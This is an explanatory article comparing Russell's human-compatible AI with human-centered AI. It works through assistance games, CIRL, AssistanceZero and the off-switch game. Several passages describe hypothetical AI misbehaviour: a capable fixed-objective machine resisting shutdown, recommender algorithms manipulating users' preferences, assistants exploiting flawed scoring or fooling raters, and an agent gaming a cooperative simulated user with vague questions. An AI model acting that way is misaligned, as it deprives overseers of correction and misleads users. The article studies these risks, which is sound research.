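# Human-Compatible AI and Human-Centered AI: Two Programs for Making AI Beneficial

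## What "human-compatible" and "human-centered" AI mean

Human-compatible AI and human-centered AI are two research programs that share the broad aim of making artificial intelligence (AI) serve people. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, leads the first. He proposes that machines should pursue human preferences while remaining uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from people's behavior. Human-centered AI, or HCAI, has no single founder. Its best-known advocate is Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, who wants designers to start from users' needs and to keep people in charge of highly automated systems.

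Consider a home thermostat that adjusts the temperature by itself, using what it has learned about the household. A researcher in Russell's program would ask how the thermostat should learn what the residents want. Someone who turns the heating down at ten at night may be worried about the gas bill, may like a cold bedroom or may be about to leave for the weekend, and would want a different temperature at seven the next morning in each case. A designer in the human-centered program would ask how the residents can see what the thermostat is doing and change it. Shneiderman (2020) also uses the thermostat as an example in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. A good one shows the room temperature and the current setting, lets residents change the setting, and signals that the change has taken effect, such as with a light or the sound of the heating coming on. It then holds the new temperature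 on its own.

Both questions come up with real products. For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (2013), Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people about living with the Nest, a networked thermostat that combines machine learning with sensors. Ten of them also took part in a three-week diary study. The participants liked the device overall but found its intelligent features less useful and less intuitive than expected. Yang and Newman give two main reasons: the system could not work out the intent behind the behavior it sensed, and users had difficulty understanding how it worked. Several participants devised workarounds. Russell's program addresses the first fault and Shneiderman's the second. A study of 23 people is too small to measure how common either fault is, but it shows that one product can have both.

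### The standard model of AI

Russell begins by criticizing how his own field defines success. The central concept in AI is the *agent*, which is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. People, robots, trading programs and thermostats are all agents in this sense. The word does not imply acting on somebody else's behalf. In what Russell calls the *standard model*, people fix an objective in advance and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. For a route planner, the objective might be to reach a destination in the least time. In reinforcement learning, where a machine learns by trial and error, the objective is set by a *reward function*, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or action, and the machine tries to maximize the total over time. The same pattern appears outside AI, where control engineers minimize cost functions and economists maximize utility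 or profit.

Russell accepts that the standard model has produced a great deal of progress. But he argued in 2022 that it will become increasingly untenable in real-world applications, because people find it so hard to specify objectives completely and correctly.

The difficulty grows with the machine's ability. Suppose engineers give a heating system a reward function that adds points whenever a hallway sensor reads 20 degrees and subtracts points for the gas it burns, but they forget to include the baby's room. A simple thermostat can do little damage because it can only turn the boiler on or off. A more capable system that also controls the vents in every room could find that it uses the least gas to keep the hallway at 20 degrees by closing the bedroom vents, including the baby's. The system would be working correctly, since this plan scores highest of all those available under the rule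 the engineers wrote.

Russell's own example is social media. His October 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* describes algorithms that maximize click-through, the rate at which users click on what a platform shows them. He argues that such algorithms learn to manipulate users' preferences, because it is easier to find things that people with predictable tastes will click on, and he calls the consequences for democratic systems disastrous. The article does not measure that effect, so the example explains the mechanism better than it proves how much harm has been done.

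Russell argues that people could not rely on switching off a misbehaving machine far more capable than its owners, although this is a commonly proposed safeguard. Such a machine would foresee the attempt and take steps against it, because it cannot achieve its objective once it is off. Alan Turing had raised the possibility of switching machines off decades earlier, without putting much faith in it. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has objected that AI systems will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell replies that a machine needs no such instinct, because staying in operation is a subgoal of whatever objective people do build in.

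The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubts Russell's warning for a different reason. He thinks a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of the goals people gave it could not fail to understand that it was causing those people problems. Russell answers that even a machine that accurately predicts a harm has no reason to choose another plan if its objective leaves that harm out. This reply succeeds for a machine that maximizes a fixed objective, but much of the disagreement about Russell's warning is over whether the most advanced systems will have that form, which the reply leaves open.

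### Russell's alternative

Russell had this worry long before 2019. His textbook with Peter Norvig, first published in 1995, closed with a section titled "What If We Do Succeed?", and by 2013 he thought this was possibly the most important question facing humanity. The label "human-compatible" came a few years later. Berkeley announced the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI), led by Russell, in August 2016 (CHAI's *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* is dated August 29). According to Popular Science's *UC Berkeley Is Investigating How To Design Robots*, Russell said in a statement at the time that having designers specify a robot's values "would probably be a disaster"; he wanted robots to observe people and learn from them. CHAI's stated goal is to turn AI research as a whole "towards provably beneficial systems".

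Russell set out the program for general readers in a book that Viking published in October 2019 and Penguin reissued in 2023 with a new afterword. Russell, in *Human Compatible*, defines the problem of control as "retaining absolute power over machines that are more powerful than us". His solution rests on three principles, which he addresses to the people who design machines. He does not mean them as rules for programmers to type in. In plain words:

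1. The machine has one purpose, to satisfy human preferences as fully as it can.
2. At the start, the machine does not know for certain what those preferences are.
3. Human behavior is the ultimate source of information about them.

*Preference* is a technical term here for how a person ranks possible futures, considering everything the person cares about, however distant. A resident who turns the dial to 23 degrees gives evidence of her preferences, but they also cover the gas bill, the sleeping baby and anything else she would weigh if she thought about it. The first principle therefore requires much more than obeying the dial. It also rules out any purpose of the machine's own, such as its survival.

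Under the second principle, the machine should give some probability, perhaps a tiny one, to every logically possible set of preferences, so that later evidence can correct any conclusion it reaches. In the third principle, Russell counts any choice between options as behavior, so leaving the thermostat alone on a cold evening is also evidence of what a person prefers.

Uncertainty would achieve little without that evidence. Suppose a thermostat assigns equal probability to the residents preferring 18 or 22 degrees and can never learn more. It could choose the setting that does best on average and then act exactly as the standard model prescribes. If it can learn from what the residents do, it may do better by waiting, asking, or leaving the decision to them. CHAI (2020) accordingly identifies two features of the new model. There is no fixed, known objective, either at design time or inside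 the machine, and information about preferences flows from people to the machine while it is running. The standard model remains a special case for the rare tasks where people can write down the objective completely.

CHAI adds that machines of this kind behave cautiously, defer to people, allow people to switch them off and are, "under some conditions", provably beneficial. The proofs concern a mathematical model called an assistance game, in which a human and a machine share one reward function that only the human knows, and they hold only as far as the model's assumptions do. Russell lists large problems that remain open. People's preferences conflict, so a machine that affects several people needs some way to weigh their preferences against one another. Preferences also change, and it could be easier for a machine to alter what people want than to provide it.

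### Where human-centered AI comes from

On October 18, 2018, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the philosopher John Etchemendy announced a plan for an institute for human-centered AI at Stanford University. Stanford HAI's *Introducing Stanford's Human-Centered AI Initiative* (2018) bases the phrase "human-centered AI" on three ideas: AI should incorporate more of the versatility and depth of the human intellect; research on AI's effects on society should accompany and guide its development; and AI's ultimate purpose should be to enhance humanity, without diminishing or replacing it. The institute opened on March 18, 2019 (Conley, *Stanford launches new Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, 2019), though some later accounts, including Xu's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), date it to 2018, the year of the announcement.

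Stanford's program included law, medicine, education and public policy from the outset. In *Stanford University launches the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Adams lists Russell among the institute's first group of Distinguished Fellows.

A few months after the launch, Wei Xu, then at Intel, published a framework aimed more directly at designers. *Toward human-centered AI* (Xu, 2019) takes the perspective of human–computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers. The framework is a triangle of technology, human factors (how people perceive, think and work with equipment) and ethics, and Xu holds that a project must address all three together. In his later handbook chapter, he writes that developers who neglect ethics risk harming people. If they neglect human factors, few people will adopt the product, and if they neglect the technology, the product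 may lack innovation and fail to scale.

In work he began to circulate in early 2020, Shneiderman distinguishes automation from human control. *Automation* is the share of a task that the system carries out without a person's action. *Human control* is people's ability to anticipate, direct, change and stop what a system does. Designers had commonly placed the two at opposite ends of a single scale, so that more of one meant less of the other. Shneiderman calls for high levels of both, which he thinks even an ordinary thermostat can offer, because residents choose the temperature and the device does all the work of maintaining it.

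Many AI researchers have tried to imitate human abilities, but Shneiderman also thinks product designers are wrong to adopt that goal. He wants them to aim for *augmentation*, which means using AI to increase what a person can do rather than to do the task for them. For example, a thermostat augments the resident's judgment if it shows what each extra degree will cost, but replaces that judgment if it picks the temperature unasked. In *Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman (2021) writes that the goal is to "amplify, rather than erode, human agency", where *agency* means a person's capacity to form aims, make decisions and act on them. Oxford University Press published his book on the subject in February 2022. His program has always covered more than interface design. On his page about the book, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2022) summarizes fifteen recommendations for governing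 AI, ranging from software engineering practices to independent oversight.

### One label with several meanings

"Human-compatible" has stayed close to Russell's proposal, while "human-centered" is used much more widely and without an agreed definition. Serafini, Barbosa and colleagues (2021) complained in *On some foundational aspects of human centered Artificial Intelligence* that the term had no clear definition, and offered their own. By their definition, a human-centered agent has explicit goals, does not harm the people around it and is never fully autonomous, so that people can always intervene to stop an action.

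Riedl (2019), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, divides human-centered AI into systems that understand people in their social and cultural setting and systems that help people understand the AI itself. The first part is close to Russell's interest in what people want, and some lists of human-centered AI institutes even include the Berkeley center.

Later reviewers found still more variety. Capel and Brereton, whose 2023 review Xu summarizes, analyzed over 250 studies and sorted them into four main themes: explainable AI, human-centered methods of design and evaluation, teamwork between people and AI, and ethics. In the systematic review *Understanding Human-Centred AI* (2025), Schmager, Pappas and Vassilakopoulou try to organize the definitions by separating the purposes of a system, the human values it should respect and the properties it should have. The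 purposes are augmentation, automation and AI autonomy. In Xu's summary, the values are ethics, protection and performance, and the properties are oversight, comprehension and integrity.

That last purpose is hard to reconcile with the other definitions. Serafini and colleagues rule out full autonomy, and Shneiderman regards autonomy as a poor goal for most products. The field's leading authors also disagree about what an AI system is to its user. Shneiderman insists that computers are not teammates or collaborators, whereas Xu accepts AI as a possible collaborator if people lead and keep the final authority. Despite the shared name, the definitions have in common only a concern for users' needs and values, and a wish that AI should strengthen people and remain under their authority.

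In the sections below, HCAI refers mainly to the strand on interfaces, user control and augmentation, for which Shneiderman is the chief source. This strand can be compared most directly with Russell's program because the two give different advice to the engineer building the thermostat.

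## How a machine can help with a goal it cannot see

An engineer building Russell's kind of thermostat first has to turn Russell's three principles into a problem that a computer can solve, usually an assistance game. In this game, the person and the machine share a reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The machine can therefore score well only by giving the person what they want, and its main evidence about that is what the person does.

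*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes an early version of a helper that can observe everything except the user's goal. On a computer desktop, for instance, it does not know which folder the user is looking for, so it gives each folder a probability, revises the probabilities as the user clicks, and offers shortcuts to the likely ones. The folder assistant compared favorably with a method other researchers had designed by hand for the same task. In two game-like tests with people, assistants of this kind substantially reduced the participants' work.

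Fern and colleagues treat the user as part of the environment, someone whose habits the helper can learn but who does not act in order to teach it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the person a second player in a game with the robot. The game, CIRL for short, is named after inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique that infers a reward function from someone's behavior and assumes that the person acts as if nobody were learning from them. But making coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor way to teach someone to make it, and a person who knows that a robot is learning might slow down, explain the steps or show it where the spare coffee is. The robot should learn to fetch coffee for its owner without adopting the owner's desire for coffee as its own goal.

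### The rules of the game

An assistance game has seven parts:

- $S$ is the set of states the world can be in. For a thermostat, a state might record the temperature of each room, the time and who is at home.
- $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the actions open to the human and to the machine (R for "robot").
- $P$ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions.
- $\Theta$ is the set of possible goals. Only the human knows which goal, $\theta$, is the real one.
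- $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ is the shared reward, which depends on the state, both actions and $\theta$.
- $P_0$ is the prior, meaning the probability of each starting state and goal before anybody has acted. Both players know it.
- $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. At 0.9, a point earned ten steps from now is worth about a third of a point earned at once.

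Play begins when chance picks a state and a goal from the prior. At every step both players see the current state, each chooses an action, and both receive the same reward. Each player sees what the other did, and the world moves to its next state. A *policy* is a player's rule for choosing actions. The human's policy can depend on $\theta$, while the machine's can depend only on what it has observed. The aim is to find the pair of policies with the highest *expected return*, the average total of discounted rewards:

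$$J(\pi^H,\pi^R)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t\ge 1}\gamma^{\,t-1}R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\right]$$

The goal $\theta$ can be, for example, a preferred temperature, a recipe, or the set of tests that software should pass. The players' interests do not conflict as the game is defined, and all the difficulty comes from the machine's ignorance of $\theta$. However, the definition makes the strong assumptions that the person knows $\theta$ and that $\theta$ stays the same throughout the game.

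The machine does not have to remember everything it has seen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved there is always a best pair of policies that depends only on the current state and the machine's *belief*, meaning the probability it currently gives to each goal.

### One round, worked through

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the game with a person and a machine that make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. The machine starts out treating every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The machine then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

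If the machine had to act before seeing anything, its average estimate of $\theta$ would be one half. It would make 50 of each item, which would be worth 50, because 90 of either one would be worth only 45 on average.

Now suppose the person makes two staples. The machine updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\theta \mid a^H)\;\propto\;P(a^H\mid\theta)\,P(\theta)$$

The new probability of each goal is proportional to its old probability multiplied by the chance that a person with that goal would have acted this way. The term $P(a^H\mid\theta)$ is the *human model*, the machine's assumption about how behavior depends on what a person wants. Suppose the model is that people make two staples when $\theta$ is below one third, two paperclips when it is above two thirds, and one of each in between. Seeing a person make two staples then rules out every value from one third upward, and the machine's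 average estimate of $\theta$ falls to one sixth. At that value, 90 staples are worth 75, 50 of each are still worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 15, so the machine makes 90 staples.

Real people are less tidy than that, and researchers often use a *noisily rational* model, in which better actions are more likely but mistakes happen:

$$P(a^H\mid\theta)\;\propto\;\exp\big(\beta\,Q(a^H;\theta)\big)$$

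Here $Q$ is the total reward the person can expect after taking the action, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the best one. For example, the person might be a staple lover ($\theta=1/6$) or a paperclip lover ($\theta=5/6$), with equal probability. If we count only the immediate value of the two items and set $\beta=1$, seeing two staples raises the probability of the staple lover from 50 to about 79 percent. With $\beta=0$ it stays at 50, because the machine assumes that people act at random. A very high $\beta$ can also make the goal harder to learn. In simulations of a robot learning from a demonstrated route, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results from intermediate values. If the robot expects perfect behavior, many different goals predict the same route, so seeing that route does not help it tell them apart.

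The same action can therefore mean different things under different models of the person. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), Lazarski and Fisac use a puzzle with two possible block shapes to illustrate how an action's meaning depends on the person's whole policy.

### Why waiting, asking and teaching pay

The machine doesn't have to be programmed to wait for the person, because waiting can earn more. In the office-supplies game, a machine that acts without watching the person first earns 50 on average. One that watches first earns 75, 50 or 75, depending on what it sees. These three cases are equally likely under the simple human model, so the average is about 66.7. Waiting is better as long as the delay reduces the earnings by less than the difference, about 16.7.

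The same arithmetic determines when the machine should ask a question. If it could learn the exact value of $\theta$ by asking the person, the average would rise to about 67.8. An answer is therefore worth up to 17.8 points before the person moves, but only about 1.1 after the machine has watched the move. Since questions take up the person's time, a machine that maximizes the shared reward would ask early or not at all. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies this reasoning to assistants built on language models. Its "conversational assistance game" includes a penalty, which users can set, for reading a question, writing an answer or receiving the wrong help.

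A machine can also be useful before it knows the goal. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) describes a person and a robot cooking together. The person wants either a sandwich (two portions of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes), but cannot say which. Both recipes need meat, so the robot can prepare that straight away while it watches what the person reaches for.

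In this game, the person can do better by choosing actions that teach the machine. Suppose someone very slightly prefers staples, with $\theta=0.49$. Working alone, this person would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each item, worth 1. But a machine that interprets people's choices as if they were working alone would infer a much stronger preference from two staples and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they give up 0.02 points, but the machine makes 50 of each, worth 50. In general, making two staples yields a total of $92(1-\theta)$, and making one of each yields 51. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the person should make one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, whereas someone who ignored the machine would do so only at exactly 1/2.

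They also tested teaching on a simulated robot that had to learn which areas of a grid were valuable. An "expert" demonstration went directly to the best spot and stayed there, whereas an instructive one visited both good areas. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot performed better after the instructive demonstrations. Malik and colleagues saw similar teaching in larger games. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons and colleagues, 2024) describes other work in which neural networks trained on an assistance game learned to share information, seek it and answer questions without being told to.

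The people in the grid and cooking experiments were also simulated. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation of the best pair of policies assumes that engineers can program both players, which is impossible for the human. A resident who doesn't know how the thermostat learns probably won't teach it well.

### How this differs from training on ratings

Developers of AI assistants have mostly used another method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers from a model, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly.

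*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Russell's university that Russell co-wrote, argues that RLHF creates bad incentives. An answer that fools the rater scores as well as one that helps. And because RLHF usually compares single answers, a model gains little from asking a clarifying question whose benefit comes two messages later. In an assistance game, the reward depends on $\theta$ and adds up over the whole interaction. Under RLHF, a coding assistant could get a top rating for a program with a bug the user has not noticed. If $\theta$ is a set of tests, some of them hidden from the user, the bug lowers the assistant's reward whether or not anyone notices it.

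This advantage depends on somebody supplying many realistic goals during training, along with a reliable way to score them. Good scoring rules are hard to write, which is partly why developers turned to ratings. With either method, an assistant can learn to exploit flawed scoring.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point to a further problem with ratings. RLHF typically forces people to pick one of two answers even when they cannot compare them. They may choose differently when they see the same pair again, and a machine that learns from their choices will then treat them as irrational. Standard assistance games have the same problem, because a reward function puts every outcome on one numerical scale and so leaves no room for options that a person cannot rank.

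### Why early games stayed small

For years the main obstacle to assistance games was computation. Fern and colleagues proved that finding the best plan for a helper that cannot see the user's goal is PSPACE-complete, which means that no fast general method is known, even when every action has a predictable effect. Their proof relies on an artificial case in which the user's actions reveal almost nothing until it is too late to help. They also showed that if the user is competent, accepts useful help and loses nothing from useless help, a simple helper that looks only one step ahead does nearly as well as one that knows the goal. The gap between them grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible goals.

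In CIRL the person is also planning, which makes the computation even harder. A planning algorithm has to consider every rule that links the person's possible goals to their possible actions. With two recipes and four options per turn (bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing), there are 16 such rules, and with ten recipes there are more than a million. Malik and colleagues avoid this by using the robot's planned response to every human action, which their algorithm already has at each step of planning, to work out directly how a person with each goal would act. Their method also works with noisily rational people, whereas the original calculation required perfectly rational ones.

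Even so, games in this line of research rarely had more than about ten possible goals, such as which kind of gemstone to collect.

### AssistanceZero and the Minecraft house

Laidlaw and colleagues built a far larger game in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. One player sees a blueprint of a house, but the other, the assistant, does not. The world is an 11 by 10 by 10 grid in which each position holds one of ten block types (counting air), and there are over 10^400 possible houses. At each step a player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. A correct placement or removal earns both players a point, and a wrong one loses a point.

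They first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes actions more likely if they led to high reward. The assistant trained this way could easily build a house it could see, but when the house was hidden, it learned to do almost nothing. Even a sensible guess about the next block is sometimes wrong, and the shared reward also depends on the person's actions, which the assistant does not control. Early in training, the clearest pattern in this noisy reward was that touching blocks tended to lose points.

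Laidlaw and colleagues improved the results slightly by rewarding the assistant only for its own actions and adding a training signal for placing the right blocks. They warn that the first change could be dangerous because the assistant and the person no longer share a reward. The assistant might gain by stopping the person from acting so that it could do the work itself.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with *tree search*, which simulates many sequences of moves and concentrates on the promising ones. AlphaZero can search because it can compute what each move leads to and how the game scores it. The Minecraft assistant can't compute either, since the next state depends on what the person does and the reward depends on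 the hidden house. The AssistanceZero network therefore uses the history of play to predict which actions look good for the assistant, how much reward lies ahead, what the person will do next, and which block belongs at each position in the finished house.

During the search, the program picks an assistant action, draws a likely human action from its predictions and computes the resulting state. It scores the step by averaging over the houses it considers possible, then repeats the process from the new state. After many such simulations, it favors the action it has visited most. Training improves the network's guesses about the house by comparing them afterward with the true one. A version of the network without memory contributed nothing useful, presumably because it could not build up evidence about the house.

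The tests used new houses and two kinds of simulated person. One imitated recordings of human players, while the other combined imitation with some planning and built at close to human speed. In the table, "Person's actions" includes only placing and breaking blocks.

| Simulated person | Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
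| Imitation | PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Imitation | PPO with both changes | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitation | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Imitation and planning | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitation and planning | Copy of a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Imitation and planning | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

With the imitation model, AssistanceZero saved the simulated person about a fifth of the work and still got more of the house built. Switching off the search after training did not change these results, so the benefit came from what the network had learned.

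The study with real people had 16 participants. After building a house once for practice, each participant built it four more times: alone, with AssistanceZero, with the copy of a human helper, and with an experienced human player who could not see the blueprint. The order of these four varied between participants to offset the effect of practice, and nobody told them which assistant they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero at 3.1 on average, of the copy at 1.7 and of the human expert at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When a player broke one or two blocks of a wall that was too high, it removed the other excess blocks.

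This is good evidence that the approach can work with real people when there are far too many goals to list. It is weaker evidence that it beats RLHF, because Laidlaw and colleagues did not run RLHF. They judged that it would not suit the task, since a rater can hardly tell whether one step to the left was better than one step up. The alternative that participants disliked was trained only to copy expert examples, the stage that normally comes before RLHF, and it learned from just nine recorded sessions of expert help. The blueprint also made the players' goals unusually clear. Few people who ask for help with a letter or a heating system know exactly what the finished result should look like.

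### What a learning algorithm can guarantee

The Minecraft results do not show how far AssistanceZero was from the best possible help. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves how close efficient algorithms can get to the best possible help in a simpler game that repeats over $T$ rounds. In each round the person acts on a preference, which may change from one round to the next. The machine sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then receive a reward between 0 and 1, which the machine sees.

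The two players start without a common language, so they have to develop one from their actions. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by *assistance regret*:

$$\text{regret}=\alpha\times(\text{reward of the best pair of policies})-(\text{reward actually earned})$$

The best pair is the one somebody would choose if they knew every preference in advance, and the players aim for a share $\alpha$ of its reward. The algorithms achieve $\alpha=1-1/e$, or about 63 percent. Regret against this target grows no faster than roughly $T^{3/4}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks toward zero. If the players agree beforehand on a code that links sequences of human actions to machine policies, the rate improves to roughly $\sqrt{T}$. Cutting the bound on the average shortfall to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many rounds at the slower rate and 100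 times as many at the faster one.

Checking every pair of policies is impractical, since even ten possible preferences and ten actions for each player give 10^20 pairs. The algorithms instead exploit diminishing returns: each new combination of a human signal and a machine response helps less when the players already have many good ones. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a share above $1-1/e$ unless RP = NP. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and RP is the class of problems a computer can solve quickly by making random choices, with a limited chance of missing a solution. Nobody knows whether the two are equal. The limit applies to the hardest cases, and particular games may allow much better results.

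The guarantee depends on conditions that a household would not meet. The person, too, has to follow a prescribed algorithm, which works out from all past preferences what an ideal joint planner would do next. The machine has to learn how well each round went. And the whole sequence of preferences has to be fixed before play starts, so that nothing the machine does can influence it. When preferences can react to earlier rounds, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on what any algorithm can learn. Their guarantee therefore doesn't cover Russell's worry that it might be easier for a machine to change what people want than to provide it.

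### What behavior leaves open

All these methods need a model of the human. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observation alone cannot provide one. They split a person's behavior into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a *planner*, the process, including any biases, that turns those wants into actions. Even if the machine knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, any reward function fits that behavior as long as the machine can choose the planner freely.

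Suppose a resident sets the heating to 23 degrees every evening and then opens a window. She may like warm rooms with fresh air, or she may want to save money and keep forgetting that the heating is on. Mathematically, she could also want nothing and act by reflex, value exactly the actions she takes, or hate warm, airy rooms and always do the opposite of what she wants. Watching her for another year would not show which explanation is right, because each one predicts her behavior perfectly.

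Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine cannot reliably infer a person's goals from her behavior by choosing the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists often do. "She values precisely the actions she takes" is a very short description once the machine knows her behavior, whereas a believable account of human biases is long. The perverse reading, in which a person has the opposite desires and acts against them, is about as simple as the sensible one. Their measure of simplicity depends on the programming language used to write the descriptions, and they concede that a contrived language could reverse the result. They therefore limit their claim to reasonable languages, a notion that nobody has fully defined.

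They answer that designers must add what they call *normative assumptions*, judgments about what people want or how they go wrong that no amount of observation can provide. There seems to be some hope of doing this, because people make such judgments about each other all the time and often agree. A researcher who has worked on assistance games notes in *Post mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later* that psychologists do something similar in experiments. They set up situations in which they can assume what participants want, such as to earn as much money as possible, and then study the errors.

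The result means that Russell's third principle needs a qualification. Behavior can be the ultimate source of information about preferences only when combined with a model of the human, and somebody has to choose that model. One option is the noisily rational formula, which works when errors are random, but systematic errors lead the machine to wrong conclusions. If the resident forgets every night to turn the heating down, a machine that assumes all errors are random will eventually infer that she likes a warm bedroom.

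A machine with a wrong model of the person it helps can do more harm than good. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) drops the assumption that people know $\theta$ from the start. In its simulations, people choose repeatedly among options whose value they discover only by trying them. An assistant that correctly modeled how they learned improved their results for all four imperfect ways of learning tested. An assistant that assumed they chose almost perfectly could leave them worse off than having no assistant. The same could happen in a new home, where a resident's first week of experiments with the thermostat is a poor guide to the temperature she will settle on.

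One reply is to build the human model from data. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of Minecraft players. The models that assumed nearly optimal play finished about 80 percent of a house in three minutes, compared with 25 percent for real people. Assistants trained with those models did worst when paired with other simulated players. The model that combined imitation with planning finished 26 percent in the same time. It learned to imitate from 18 sessions with five people, which suggests that a usable human model doesn't need much data, at least for a narrow task. Another reply is to let the machine learn about a person's limitations while it helps. *More Than Irrational* (2025) describes an assistant that estimates how a person's memory and beliefs fall short and decides which past observation to remind the person of. Both replies reduce the practical danger, but they don't refute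 Armstrong and Mindermann, because the designers still decide which behavior counts as a mistake.

### Assistance games and today's chatbots

Laidlaw and colleagues outline how developers could train a chatbot this way. Each message would be an action, and $\theta$ would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the chatbot had completed the task.

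Several recent projects use parts of this approach. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) trains an assistant with a simulated user, and the best time to ask depends on whether a question can raise the expected accuracy of the answer. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), the simulated user withholds parts of the request and the number of exchanges is limited. Tests with real people then measure the quality of the resulting assistants' output and the burden on the user.

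The simulated user is another kind of human model, and it can mislead in the same ways. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes an agent that was rewarded for the information it obtained. Its simulated user was so cooperative that any vague question, such as whether there was anything else to add, led it to reveal the next piece of the request. The agent soon asked little but vague questions, which failed in harder cases that called for precise ones. Training with a stricter simulated user fixed the problem. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found more generally that chatbots are poor substitutes for users, and that assistants did worse when the user was simulated by a model trained on real users' messages. An assistant that has practiced only with an overly cooperative chatbot may therefore seem more capable than it is.

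There is little sign that leading laboratories train their main assistants by solving assistance games. According to the retrospective on the bandit research, the approach "never really saw much traction". By 2022 the default was to train a reward model on people's preferences and optimize against it, with no human acting alongside the AI and no explicit treatment of people's uncertainty about what they want. The retrospective attributes this to the difficulty of applying assistance games to large models and complicated settings, and adds that the theory was not very fruitful. That is one researcher's judgment, and some companies may use elements of the approach, since they disclose only part of how they train their models.

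## When an uncertain machine lets itself be switched off

Russell expects a capable machine with a fixed objective to resist being switched off, and he expects a machine to let people switch it off if it is unsure what they want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when that prediction holds, using an assistance game with a single decision. Its proof is the simplest basis for CHAI's claim that uncertain machines would let people switch them off.

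Researchers call a machine *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or stop it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes a more exact definition from Soares and colleagues (2015). They call a system corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", even though a rational agent would resist by default. This standard is demanding because it covers interventions that the machine calculates to be mistakes.

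### Act, stop or ask

Suppose the residents of a house are due back tonight from a trip, and the heating system could warm every room before they arrive. Let $U$ be the value of this plan to them, compared with leaving the house cold. $U$ is high if they are bringing home a tired baby. It is negative if they have decided to stay away another night, because the plan would then waste gas. The residents know which it is and the system does not. It has three options:

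- It can carry out the plan at once, which is worth the average of $U$, or $\mathbb{E}[U]$.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can tell the residents about the plan and wait, and they then either let it proceed or switch it off. If they always judge correctly, the plan goes ahead only when $U$ is positive, so waiting is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$.

Whatever $U$ turns out to be, the larger of $U$ and 0 is at least as big as either of them. The same holds for the averages:

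$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]\;\ge\;\max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

Waiting is therefore never worse than the better of the other two options. It is better than both whenever the machine gives some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad.

Suppose the system treats every value of $U$ from −40 to +60 as equally likely. Acting at once is worth 10 on average, the midpoint of that range. There is a 60 percent chance that $U$ is positive, and in those cases it averages 30. In the other 40 percent of cases, if the system waits, the residents stop the plan and nothing is lost. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average, which is 8 more than acting at once.

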